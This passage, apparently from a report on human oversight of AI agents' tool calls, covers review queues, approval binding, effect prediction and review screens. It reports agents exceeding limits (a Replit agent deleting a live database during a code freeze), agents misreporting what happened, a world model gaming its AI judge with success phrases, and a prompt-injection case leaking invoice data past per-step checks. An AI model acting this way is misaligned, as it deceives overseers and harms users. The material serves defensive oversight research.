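Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. Exponentially distributed review times have a *v* of 1, which gives the 3.3-minute wait in the table. If 95% of reviews took three minutes and 5% took 43, the mean would still be five minutes, but the wait would double to 6.7 minutes. Moving long investigations out of the main queue can therefore shorten the wait for the other calls considerably.

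### Pressure to approve quickly

Waits grow quickly near full load because of the term *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), which is 1 when a reviewer is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Small changes in the time spent on each call then have large effects on the wait. If the company's five reviewers skimmed and took 4.5 minutes per call instead of 5, the mean wait would drop from 4.3 minutes to 1.8. If they read more carefully and took 5.5 minutes, it would eventually rise to about 14.

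Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar conclusion from a model of people who check AI output. In the model, each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the last but delays everything behind it. When the queue is congested, reviewers save time by letting more low- and medium-risk items through unchecked and spending less time on the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this mathematically and did not observe it in real reviewers. Their model includes the later work of repairing missed errors, which a reviewer under pressure may not consider, so real reviewers could check even less.

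Erlang C also does not account for accuracy. With six reviewers, the mean wait is a minute, but each person decides about 85 calls a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of calls and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further call, down to 20%. If reliability starts to fall after 25 calls, it reaches that minimum after 65. Keeping everyone within 25 calls would take 21 reviewers, more than three times as many as are needed to keep the wait to a minute. The simulation's numbers are assumptions, so they can't be used to set a real limit, but they show that a queue can have short waits and still have too few reviewers for accurate decisions.

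*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-stakes fields, sets the limit on reviewers' daily workload from an institution's own records. The institution plots workload against errors, such as wrong approvals and later reversals, and caps it below the point where errors start to rise. If *Q* is the backlog, *A* the new work and *K* the cap, all in hours of review, the next period's backlog is max(0, *Q* + *A* − *K*). The backlog therefore grows whenever new work exceeds the cap. With a cap of 50 hours a day, for example, 700 five-minute reviews arriving in one day would add more than eight hours to the backlog.

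*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the number of calls sent for approval per reviewer, risk level and period, and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each entry. When calls exceed the limit, the system should slow agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Pausing agents is the quickest option, since trained reviewers are rarely available at short notice.

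### The order of review

A held call does no damage while it waits, so if reviewers eventually reach every call, the order of the queue does not change how many harmful calls they see. The order does affect which work is delayed, which calls expire and which calls reviewers read before they tire.

Suppose one reviewer at the example company has three calls waiting at 10:00, and each takes five minutes.

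| Held call | Arrived | Chance of harm × loss | Needed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit to an internal note | 9:40 | 0.1% × $200 = $0.20 | 17:00 |
| Email to the auditors | 9:50 | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | 12:00 |
| Payment to a supplier | 9:55 | 0.2% × $20,000 = $40 | 10:08 |

If the reviewer takes the oldest call first, they decide on the payment at 10:15, which is too late. If they take the call with the highest expected loss first, they decide on the payment after the email, at 10:10, which is also too late. The payment meets its deadline only if they take the call with the nearest deadline first. They then decide on it at 10:05, and the other two calls still meet their deadlines.

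First come, first served, which *Flow-by-Flow* uses, is simple and prevents anyone from jumping the queue by describing a call as urgent. Ranking by expected loss puts the riskiest calls in front of rested reviewers, which helps if attention declines during a shift. Deadline order works well while reviewers can keep up, but when the queue is overloaded, they may spend their time on calls that expire anyway and miss one deadline after another. The task's owner or the affected system should set the deadline, not the agent, because an attacker who controlled the agent could claim that every harmful call was urgent.

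Any ranking can leave low-ranked calls waiting. Suppose five reviewers have 509 calls to review, and 80% of the calls have priority over the rest. The priority calls would wait two minutes on average and the others more than 13. If one reviewer went home, the remaining four would still get to all the priority calls, but they would leave three low-ranked calls an hour unreviewed. More than a quarter of the low-ranked calls would never reach a reviewer, a problem engineers call starvation.

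The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a call's rank as it waits. If the company added $1 to each call's score per minute, the $0.20 edit would outrank a newly arrived $40 payment after 40 minutes, and a $200 call that arrived more than 200 minutes after the edit would never outrank it. Ageing spreads delay more fairly but does not add reviewing time. Scores also have to rise fast enough for a call to reach the front before it expires.

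### Ranking by accumulated risk

Ranking by expected loss requires an estimate of each call's risk. Security centres have a method for this, risk-based alerting, which scores an alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine or account. Uetz and colleagues, who collected the practitioners' success stories mentioned earlier, published a systematic test of the method in September 2026. They used eight sets of labelled alerts from one company's network and four test environments. Each set contained between 170 and 23,116 alerts and covered between 11 minutes and 27 days.

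Their software scored each alert with a weighted average of five features: its official severity, the number of alerts on the same machine within about a minute, the number of different rules triggered there within about an hour, how rare that type of alert was, and how irregularly that type occurred. To test the method on unfamiliar data, the researchers set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven.

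A randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by severity alone. The number of different rules triggered was the best single feature, at 87%. Rarity and irregularity did no better than chance on their own.

The reduction in work depends on how far down the list an analyst reads. For the two datasets with the lowest share of true alerts, the researchers considered an analyst who reads only the top 10%.

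| Dataset | All alerts | True alerts | True alerts in the top 10%, combined score | True alerts in the top 10%, severity only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 9,186 | 44 | 43 | about 29 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 1,819 | 51 | 50 | about 8 |

The analyst would skip 90% of the alerts and miss one true alert in each dataset. The paper does not count missed attacks. An analyst who misses one alert can still detect an attack that raises several, but a harmful tool call may raise only one.

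The method would probably work less well in an approval queue. Each alert's score used alerts from before and after it, so the hour-long measure needs a delay of about 30 minutes. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the 92% dropped to 75%, barely above the result for severity alone. They call this manageable, but an approval queue usually needs a ranking as soon as the call arrives, and holding the call may prevent the later events that would have exposed an attack.

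Only one dataset contained the activity of real users, and the attack in it was simulated. The researchers also note that attackers could spread out their steps to avoid a high score, and that nobody has yet tested the effect on analysts' fatigue. Still, the best-performing feature has a useful counterpart in an approval queue. An agent that reads the customer database, builds a spreadsheet and emails it outside the organization may trigger three different rules within an hour, and the email should then move up the queue.

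Risk scores save less work in an approval queue than in a security centre, because every held call needs a decision. If the company's reviewers read only the highest-scoring 10%, the other 458 calls would expire, unless the company changed the gate to allow them.

### One decision for several calls

Grouping similar calls reduces the number of decisions without leaving any calls unread. If an agent prepares 20 payment reminders from one template, a reviewer can check the template and the list of recipients once instead of opening 20 entries.

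Approving calls as a group can let a harmful one through. About 1.8% of the calls stopped by the 5% gate are harmful. If harmful calls were spread independently, a group of 20 would have a 30% chance of containing at least one. If it contained exactly one, a reviewer who opened a single entry at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. Denying the whole group to stop a harmful call would block up to 19 legitimate ones.

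Grouping is therefore safest when the software can verify that the calls are alike in every respect that matters. The 20 reminders should all use the same tool and template and go to customers already on file, and each should contain data only about its recipient. The screen should list whatever differs, such as names and amounts, and give any exception its own entry. Calls should not be grouped just because they belong to the same task. The sales summary and the email to the auditors share a task, but a reviewer who approves the summary has not agreed to let the email leave the company.

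### Who reviews the call

The company can send each held call to someone who knows the affected system. In one *SARC* example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more go to a group of procurement managers. A manager may recognise a supplier that a general reviewer would have to look up.

But specialisation makes calls wait longer. When six general reviewers share the 509 calls, the mean wait is one minute. If the company split the reviewers into three pairs, each with a third of the calls, the mean wait would rise to five minutes, because one pair could be overloaded while another sat idle. If specialists needed four minutes per call instead of five, the wait would fall to about 1.9 minutes. A compromise is to send specialists only the calls that need special knowledge and leave the rest in the common queue.

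The person who requested the work should not be the only approver of a consequential call. An employee who wants the sales figures sent today has a reason to overlook a problem with sending them, and a dishonest employee could use the agent to do something they could not do openly. Cloudflare's sample code for several approvers doesn't check that they are different from the requester, so a developer has to add that check. The agent's account must not have permission to approve calls either, or the agent could release its own.

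*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent software, recommends requiring two approvers or a closely logged emergency procedure for irreversible or destructive operations. If either approver can stop a call and each independently catches 75% of harmful ones, together they catch about 94%. If each catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, together they catch about 25%. They would probably catch even fewer if each assumes the other has read the call properly.

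### Expiry, and what the agent does meanwhile

The system should deny any call that nobody reviews in time. If it approved them by default, calls would go through unreviewed whenever reviewers fell behind, and an attacker could cause this by flooding the queue. *SARC* denies a €50,000 purchase order after ten minutes without a decision. UT Austin's lecture likewise teaches programmers never to treat an operator's unavailability as permission.

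*SARC* ties the time limit to how long an action can be undone before undoing it gets harder. That suits an action that has already run, but for a held call it makes more sense to base the limit on when the result stops being useful. The auditors may need their figures by noon, while an edit to an internal note can wait until tomorrow.

*SARC* also compares the ten-minute limit with the mean wait, which hides how often calls miss the limit. With five reviewers, the mean wait is 4.3 minutes. But if calls stayed in the queue past the limit, 14% would wait more than ten minutes for a reviewer to open them, and 36% would still lack a decision at ten minutes because review takes time. With six reviewers, those shares would be 1% and 18%. A team should therefore choose its staffing by the share of calls that expire as well as by the mean wait.

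An agent should get different messages for an expired call and a rejected one. In *SARC*'s procedure, a rejection sends the agent back to plan again, while a timeout ends its run. If a company lets the agent continue after a timeout, it should tell the agent that nobody reviewed the call, so that the agent does not mistake a staffing problem for an objection to the call.

The agent can stay paused while a call waits for approval. After approval, Cloudflare's software reruns the code from the start, using the recorded results of completed steps, and then makes the approved call. This avoids repeating earlier actions, but the recorded results may be out of date. If the program read a bank balance on Monday and a reviewer approved the call on Thursday, the program would continue with Monday's balance.

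The agent can also do work that does not depend on the answer. It could draft the next report while the auditors' email waits, but it should not change the spreadsheet under review or look for another way to send it.

*SARC* suggests giving the planning model a summary of the gate's rules, so that it proposes fewer calls that need review. If this halved the company's 509 held calls, three reviewers could handle the rest with a mean wait of about 2.9 minutes. The gate still has to check every call, because the model may misunderstand the rules or use the summary to find actions they do not cover.

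### Tying the approval to the call

Waiting also means that the call that runs may differ from the one the reviewer read. Suppose a reviewer approves the email to the auditors after the agent has removed the second sheet. The agent then rebuilds the spreadsheet from the customer database, and the second sheet, with the customers' details, returns under the same file name. If the approval covers only "send the figures to the auditors", it is still valid, and the email goes out with those details attached.

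UT Austin's lecture shows how to prevent this:

1. The software prepares the complete call without running it, including the targets, values, timing and attached content.
2. It computes a digest, a short code derived from that content. Any change to the content produces a different digest.
3. The reviewer approves that digest. The record includes the reviewer's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a number that can be used only once.
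4. Just before running the call, the software checks the digest, the expiry time and the number again. It also checks that the conditions the reviewer relied on still hold.
5. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new call for review. Otherwise it runs the call and records what actually happened.

The single-use number stops an agent from paying the same invoice twice on one approval. The 15 minutes start when the reviewer approves, so they are separate from the limit on how long a call may wait for a decision.

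The software has to check conditions because a call's effects can change even when the call stays the same. The lecture's example is a make-up quiz for one student, which the software may publish only if nobody has attempted it and it is not already public. For the auditors' email, the software would have to confirm that the mailing list still contains the same people. Conditions can still change between the last check and the action. The affected system can guard against this by making the check part of the operation itself, for example by updating a record only if its version number has not changed.

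Groups need the same protection. In one of the lecture's exercises, a tool is about to publish grades for 120 students when one score changes after approval. If one digest covers the whole file, the change cancels all 120 approvals. A separate digest for each grade would let the other 119 go out, but the reviewer may have approved the grades as a set. The company has to decide between one digest and separate digests before the reviewer sees the group.

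A reviewer's edit can also break a rule, for example if correcting a typo in the email's recipient changes it to a forbidden address. *SARC* therefore sends an edited call through the gate again before it can run.

Exact approval sometimes makes people review a call again after a trivial change. The lecture illustrates what can happen without it using an incident from July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze. The instruction to change nothing was not technically enforced, and nobody had seen the exact command before it ran.

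### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable costs of running an agent that does customer service work in banking. The estimate excludes the fixed costs of infrastructure and maintenance. McKinsey says tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, are "frequently" 20% to 25% of the variable costs. It also expects experts to review 10% to 20% of agent runs when a bank takes on new customers. It gives no sample or method for these figures.

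If both sets of figures applied to the same task, the human time for one reviewed run would cost about 14 to 38 times as much as the tokens for an average run. McKinsey notes that the balance differs for work such as writing code, which uses many more tokens, and for predictable tasks that need less oversight. A bank should therefore measure its own review times before budgeting with these percentages.

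At $4 for a five-minute review, each reviewer costs the example company $48 an hour. Five reviewers cost $2,400 for a ten-hour day, and a sixth adds $480. The sixth reviewer cuts the total waiting time across the 509 calls by about 28 hours, at about $17 per hour saved. That is worth paying if the delays hold up employees or customers, but not if the agents are doing work that can wait overnight.

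The two gates differ much more in cost. At a 75% catch rate, the 5% gate with five reviewers costs about $356 per harmful call stopped, while the 0.4% gate with one reviewer costs about $77. Switching from the 0.4% gate to the 5% gate would stop about one more harmful call every two days, at roughly $3,700 per additional call stopped, before the cost of wrong denials. At a loss of $20,000 per harmful call, the switch would still be worthwhile, but only if reviewers caught the same share of harmful calls among 509 held calls as among 48.

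## Working out what a held call would do

The person reviewing the email to the auditors needs to know about the second sheet, but the text of the call doesn't mention it. Software can look for such effects in five ways: reading what the tool's maker has declared about it, requesting a dry run from the target system, running the call on a copy of that system, tracing where the data came from, or having a language model predict the result. Some of these methods give the reviewer facts, but others give guesses that are easy to mistake for facts.

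### Commands that hide their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. It classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

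Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects; some reports had both problems. For example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asked the user to approve a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command, which would have let it change any file the same way without approval. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because approving `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code the script contains.

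The study cannot show how often approval goes wrong, because people rarely report approvals that went well. An AI system labelled the reports using definitions the researchers developed by analysing the first 100 themselves, and the researchers then reviewed its labels. Prompts that described an action's effects would have addressed a cause of the problem in only 31 reports, or 11%.

Asking the agent to describe the effects is not a good substitute. In 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it made false claims about what had happened.

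### Declared effects

A tool's description can state that the tool deletes records, sends data outside the company or only reads data. Software can look this up almost instantly without running anything. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a safety check that reads the tool's description and usage limits, where these exist, along with the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call.

For the email to the auditors, a declaration might read: "This tool sends a message and its attachments to the listed recipients, and nobody can recall it." That is true of every email the tool sends, so it doesn't help the reviewer find the second sheet. Declarations are more useful for narrow tools whose arguments determine what will happen, such as one that deletes a single invoice by number. A declaration for a tool that runs shell commands would have to cover almost any effect.

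Declarations can also be wrong. A developer may add a function and forget to update the description, or a malicious supplier may describe a tool as read-only when it is not. Yan's gate, which uses a language model to label tools from their descriptions, would inherit such errors.

### Dry runs by the target system

A dry run uses the current data of the system that would carry out the call. The gate often lacks this data. The version control program Git, for example, can list the files that its clean-up command would delete. An email system could list everyone on a mailing list, and a payment system could calculate the fee and check the balance.

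A dry run usually takes little more than an extra request, but it works only if the system's developers built the function, and it covers only the effects they included. A dry run of a deletion may list the records but leave out the automatic messages that go to customers when those records are deleted.

Some dry runs list commands instead of effects. For example, the build program Make can print the commands it would run. If one of them starts a script that deletes source files, the output shows the script's name but not the deletion. Zhong and colleagues used this kind of indirection in some of their tests.

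A dry run's result can also go out of date. A call to delete all draft invoices older than 90 days might match 12 invoices at ten o'clock and 300 after an import at eleven. The system should therefore repeat the dry run as part of its final check before running an approved call.

### Running the call on a copy

Software can also run the call on a disposable copy of the system and compare the copy before and after, which can reveal effects that nobody declared. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the component reads the user's login key and changes the command-line settings. A copy with suitable monitoring would record both actions.

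Running a held call on a copy of the system takes time and storage, and the call has to run again on the live system if the reviewer approves it. The second run may not match the first, because a command can download a newer version of a package the second time. Malicious software may also detect a test environment and do nothing harmful there.

YoloFS, the filesystem with an undo function mentioned earlier, avoids the second run. Zhong and colleagues built it to sit between the agent and the disk, and it works as follows:

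1. The agent's commands run without a prompt for each one. YoloFS stages their changes, which means that it stores them separately and leaves the original files alone, while the agent sees the files as if they had changed.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
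3. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens certain files. The question names the file and the operation. If no answer comes, YoloFS denies access.
4. At the end, the user sees all the remaining changes and either commits them to the disk or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself.

The user therefore judges changes that have already happened in the staged files, and no longer has to guess them from a command.

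The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged a small project. In some, the damage was visible in a short script, while in others it was inside a compiled program whose source code the agent did not have. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a program meant to check code style had deleted two files.

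Claude Code accepted the damage in the other three tasks because it seemed to fit the goal. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but treated it as normal. The changes were still staged, so a user could have discarded them, but no people took part in the test and it is unclear how many would have. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. In a separate speed test, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to check one by one.

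On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. It slowed file operations only slightly. Reading and writing staged files was at most about 2% slower than on an ordinary disk, and committing the 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

The larger limitation is that YoloFS covers only files. A company can copy its own database, but not its bank or its auditors' mail server. If a test copy is still connected to the real payment service, the trial run makes a real payment. Cutting the connection prevents this, but the program may then stop at the payment, before the later steps that the reviewer needs to see. A simulated payment service lets the program continue, but its responses are only as realistic as its developer made them.

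### Tracing where data came from

A call can also be harmful because of what happened before it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The work then goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the invoices, as the task requires.
2. It reads a note from a supplier, in which an attacker has planted instructions.
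3. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The file is still inside the company, so this step breaks no rule.
4. It asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

Each step passes its own check, but together the steps send the auditor what the user had forbidden. A dry run of the last step would list the recipient and attachment without showing that anything was wrong.

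The Cumulative Consent Ledger consists of an approval screen and a monitor that traces lineage. The monitor keeps its own record of each operation, including the actual arguments, the files and people involved, and the observed effects. It never relies on the agent's account, and the attacker in the researchers' scenario cannot alter the record.

Each new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind file *z*, and the agent writes a new file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

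*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The new file's set therefore contains every source of every input. Since `report.csv` came from the raw rows, it keeps them in its ancestry even if the agent renames or copies it. Before the email goes out, the monitor works out the combined effect, which is that a file made from raw invoice rows would reach the auditor. It compares this with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts:

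- **Unknown** means that the record is too incomplete to judge the call.
- **Violation** means that the effect would break the user's restriction.
- **Allowed** covers everything else.

The test for missing evidence comes first, so that a gap in the record never counts as proof of safety.

Tracing a file back to the raw rows isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a proper file of totals also comes from those rows. The monitor has to determine whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. That is easy if a dedicated tool did the work and recorded the operation, but harder if the agent wrote its own script. An agent that has read the rows could also retype them into an email without opening the file again. To catch this, the monitor would have to treat everything the agent has read as a possible source, and after a long session almost any message might then appear to contain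 sensitive data.

### How well the lineage monitor works

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction and 120 matching harmless ones. It detected 107 of the violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It detected 38 of the 40 violations visible in the call itself and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. On the harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The violations were five scripted versions of each of 24 attacks, so they were less varied than 120 separate attacks would be.

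The researchers also used the monitor as a gate for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each model went through 120 runs with an attack, once with every call approved and once with the gate blocking both violations and unknowns. The gate cut the number of runs with executed harm from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. It also blocked some legitimate work, reducing the number of harmless tasks completed from 104 to 100 of 120 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no language model.

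The researchers removed parts of the monitor one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They also tested it against attacks adapted to it, and with an incomplete event record. The results below are for Llama.

| Version of the test | Multi-step violations detected, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 | Runs with executed harm, of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage links between files | 48 | 6 | 18 |
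| No memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Part of the event record missing | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Without the user's restriction, the monitor missed more than half of the multi-step violations and raised three times as many false alerts. It therefore needs that restriction as well as information about which data is sensitive. When part of the record was missing, harm from executed actions hardly rose because the gate also blocked unknown cases, but this reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Many companies would face this problem because their agents use outside services that do not report everything they do.

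Of the monitor's 112 alerts, 107 were correct, which is a precision of 95.5%. But half of the test cases were violations. If only one call in 1,000 were harmful, the same recall of 89.2% and false-positive rate of about 4.2% would give

precision = (0.001 × 0.892) ÷ (0.001 × 0.892 + 0.999 × 0.042) ≈ 2%

At the example company, that would mean about 9 correct alerts and 416 false ones a day. The test produced five false positives in 120 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, which would put precision anywhere from 5% down to 1%. The monitor might do better in ordinary use because the harmless test cases closely resembled the attacks.

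Even when an alert is false, its statement about where a file came from can be true, and the reviewer can check that statement against the recorded events. The researchers' own study of reviewers did not settle whether such statements help people make better decisions.

### Predicting the effects with a language model

A language model can predict the result of almost any call, including one to an outside service that nobody can copy. Researchers call a model used in this way a world model. *SeerGuard* (2026) predicts what a phone's screen will show after an agent's next action and uses the prediction to judge the action's risk. *SafePred* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate computers. Its analysis of failures found that such a check is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the written safety policy.

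*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured the quality of these predictions on 2,170 agent actions whose real results were known. An AI judge compared each prediction with the real result and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The average of these ratings gave a score out of 100. The best model averaged 58.71. The top scores by type of action were 70.10 for calls to external tools, 59.18 for terminal commands and 37.82 for web searches. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities with each of three judges.

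These scores are not percentages of correct predictions. If a file existed before the agent started work, the test only requires its predicted contents to be plausible. This matters to reviewers because a model could score well by inventing a believable spreadsheet for the auditors' email, without mentioning the customers' details.

Training can also make these models' predictions misleading. During training, Qwen-AgentWorld learned to add phrases saying, for example, that the operation had completed successfully, because these raised its score from the AI judge. The developers added fixed tests of correctness to counter this. A reviewer who reads such a phrase beside a held call could easily mistake it for a finding.

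Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76 on the same terminal test. The score rose to 65.42 when the researchers also supplied material from 20 past sessions and kept track of what each action had changed. Recorded examples of real results helped more than general rules drawn from them, so a company's own logs may be the best material for improving predictions.

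Errors become far more serious over several steps. Long and colleagues had an agent do household tasks in a text game while a model predicted the game's responses. The agent succeeded in 97% of tasks in the predicted game, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed its actions in the real one. An agent that played the real game directly succeeded in 93%. In one case, the model accepted a command that the game did not support, and its later predictions stayed consistent with that mistake. When the model was given past sessions and state tracking, the replay succeeded in 85% of tasks. A coherent account of a long plan is therefore poor evidence that the plan would work as described.

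### Predictions as a safety check

A reviewer does not need every detail of the result if the prediction reliably reveals the danger. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records of office-type workflows and simulated household tasks to test whether seven models could predict that an agent's current action, or one of the next few, would break a safety rule. Because most actions were harmless, some models had high overall accuracy despite missing many risky actions. At the example company's base rate, a model that always answered "no risk" would be 99.9% accurate and miss every risky action. Several models also missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the current action.

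The researchers then let predictions block actions by four agents. In the workflows, this raised every agent's score for following safety rules by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but task completion fell for three of the four, by up to 8 points. In the household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent and fell for three. The checks also increased token use 6.3-fold in the workflows and 3.2-fold in the household tasks.

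An agent can score well on safety because it gets little done, as the researchers found when they altered the predictions. With one agent, they kept each verdict but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by 3.5 points compared with normal predictions, while task completion fell by 10.5. The gate could still block actions, but the agent probably had more trouble finding an acceptable alternative. When the researchers reversed the verdicts, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7.

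Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with results from running each action in a separate copy. The same agent scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion with these results, compared with 85.1 and 82.4 with predictions. Accurate information about one action did not prevent violations later in the task. Because the reader was an AI agent, the comparison doesn't show which kind of information would help a person more.

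Predictions may be least accurate for the calls where reviewers most need them. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the output of machine learning programs, notes that a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs. A company's logs have a similar bias because they contain mostly harmless calls. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In one of Zhao and colleagues' recorded sessions, an agent received a prediction of zero risk and went ahead without checking further.

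### Assembling the statement for one call

Working out what the email to the auditors would do takes more than one method. The email tool's declaration shows that nobody can recall the message, and a dry run can list the real recipients. Software can open the spreadsheet and count the customers on the second sheet. Lineage shows where the customer details came from, which would matter even more if the agent had changed the column names. A language model can turn these facts into a readable sentence, but it should not add other facts. If the company uses a prediction, the screen should label it as one.

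The software can run the checks that need little computation on every call and save the more demanding ones for calls that the gate holds. In the earlier example, the gate held 208 of 10,000 calls, so predicting effects only for held calls would take about 2% as many predictions as doing so for every call.

Some questions will remain unanswered, such as whether the auditors' address forwards mail to someone else. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending calls with an "unknown" verdict to a reviewer and stating what evidence is missing. Reviewers could then approve legitimate work that a strict gate would block, but these calls could also fill the queue. At the rates in their test, the example company's reviewers would receive about 167 harmless unknown calls a day and one harmful one every two days. Filling the gaps in the event record would spare reviewers many of those calls.

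## Showing the reviewer the call and its consequences

Once the software works out what a held call would do, it has to show the result to a reviewer who may spend half a minute on it. The reviewer needs to find the important fact in that time, compare it with what the user wanted, and have a way to check it.

### The parts of a review screen

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for their lineage monitor that begins by quoting the user's original restriction word for word. In their invoice case, the attachment is wrong because the user specified "summary totals only", and a paraphrase such as "send the invoice report to the auditor" would omit that restriction. A user may have forgotten the exact instruction by the time the prompt appears, and an appointed reviewer has never seen it. If the user set no restriction, the screen can quote the request and any company rule that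 applies.

The screen then shows the exact call, including the tool, the file and the recipient. The software takes these details from its own record, not from the agent's description. The screen should show the recipient's full address, because a display name such as "Auditors" can hide a wrong address.

The combined consequence appears directly above the buttons. In the invoice case, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor, without calling this a violation. Yan likewise wrote prompts that described each action without recommending approval. Neutral wording also suits the lineage monitor because most of its alerts at the example company would be false, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore a "violation" label.

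Each claim in the statement needs a link to the specific sheet or log entry that supports it. If the link opens the top of a long log, the reviewer still has to search for the entry.

The screen should also show what the software could not establish. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested several displays of an agent's work. One participant preferred the display that showed what the agent had been unable to find, because the others suggested confidence where there was none. A blank space can mislead in the same way, since a reviewer may read it as "nothing to report".

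Finally, the screen should show whether anyone can undo the effect. Salerno and colleagues conclude that users care about whether an action is reversible, whether it matches what they wanted, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The word "reversible" alone is too vague to be much use, so the screen should give details that show how long a mistake would remain correctable, such as "Deleted records stay in the recycle bin for 30 days."

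*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes also showing the reviewer the likely results of alternatives. In its example, an agent proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, and the screen would show a simulated 30% risk of delay beside a later flight that costs $50 more and has no such risk. Four of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. But every extra option needs its own prediction and gives the reviewer more to read, so it makes sense to offer one only when there is an obvious safer version of the call.

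### Two screens for the same email

Suppose the agent at the example company is about to send the sales figures to the auditors, with the customers' details still on the second sheet. A bad screen might read:

> Send email to auditors
>
> The agent has prepared the quarterly sales summary and is ready to send it to the company's auditors.
>
> Risk: low. This action requires approval.
>
> Approve | Always approve emails to this recipient | Deny

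Apart from the risk rating, everything on this screen is true. The agent did prepare a summary, and the email is addressed to the auditors. But nothing gives the reviewer a reason to open the attachment, and the "low" rating discourages it. The middle button would also let a hurried reviewer approve every later email to the same address with one decision.

A good screen for the same call might contain the following.

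| Part | What the reviewer sees |
| --- | --- |
| Request | "Send the quarter's sales figures to the company's auditors." |
| Company rule | Customers' personal details must not leave the company without the data protection officer's consent. |
| Exact call | Send one email to an outside address (shown in full), with the attachment `Q3-sales.xlsx`, which has two sheets. |
| If this call runs | The auditors will receive the sales figures and, on the second sheet, the names and addresses of 4,200 customers. |
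| Evidence | Open the second sheet. Open the log entry in which the agent copied the customer table into this file. |
| Not known | Whether the auditors' address forwards mail to anyone else. |
| Undo | Nobody can recall the email once it has gone. |
| Choices | Approve, remove the second sheet and check again, or deny with a reason. |

The reviewer can open the second sheet and check in a few seconds whether the statement is true. The option to remove the sheet lets the reviewer stop the leak and still send the auditors their figures.

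### How a consequence statement could help or harm

Without the statement, a reviewer would have to read the log, notice that the agent had opened the customer database, work out which file the data went into, open that file and compare its contents with the request. The statement spares the reviewer most of this work, but the reviewer may believe it without checking. If it is wrong or incomplete, the reviewer may do worse than with no statement, because a bare command might have prompted them to look at the file.

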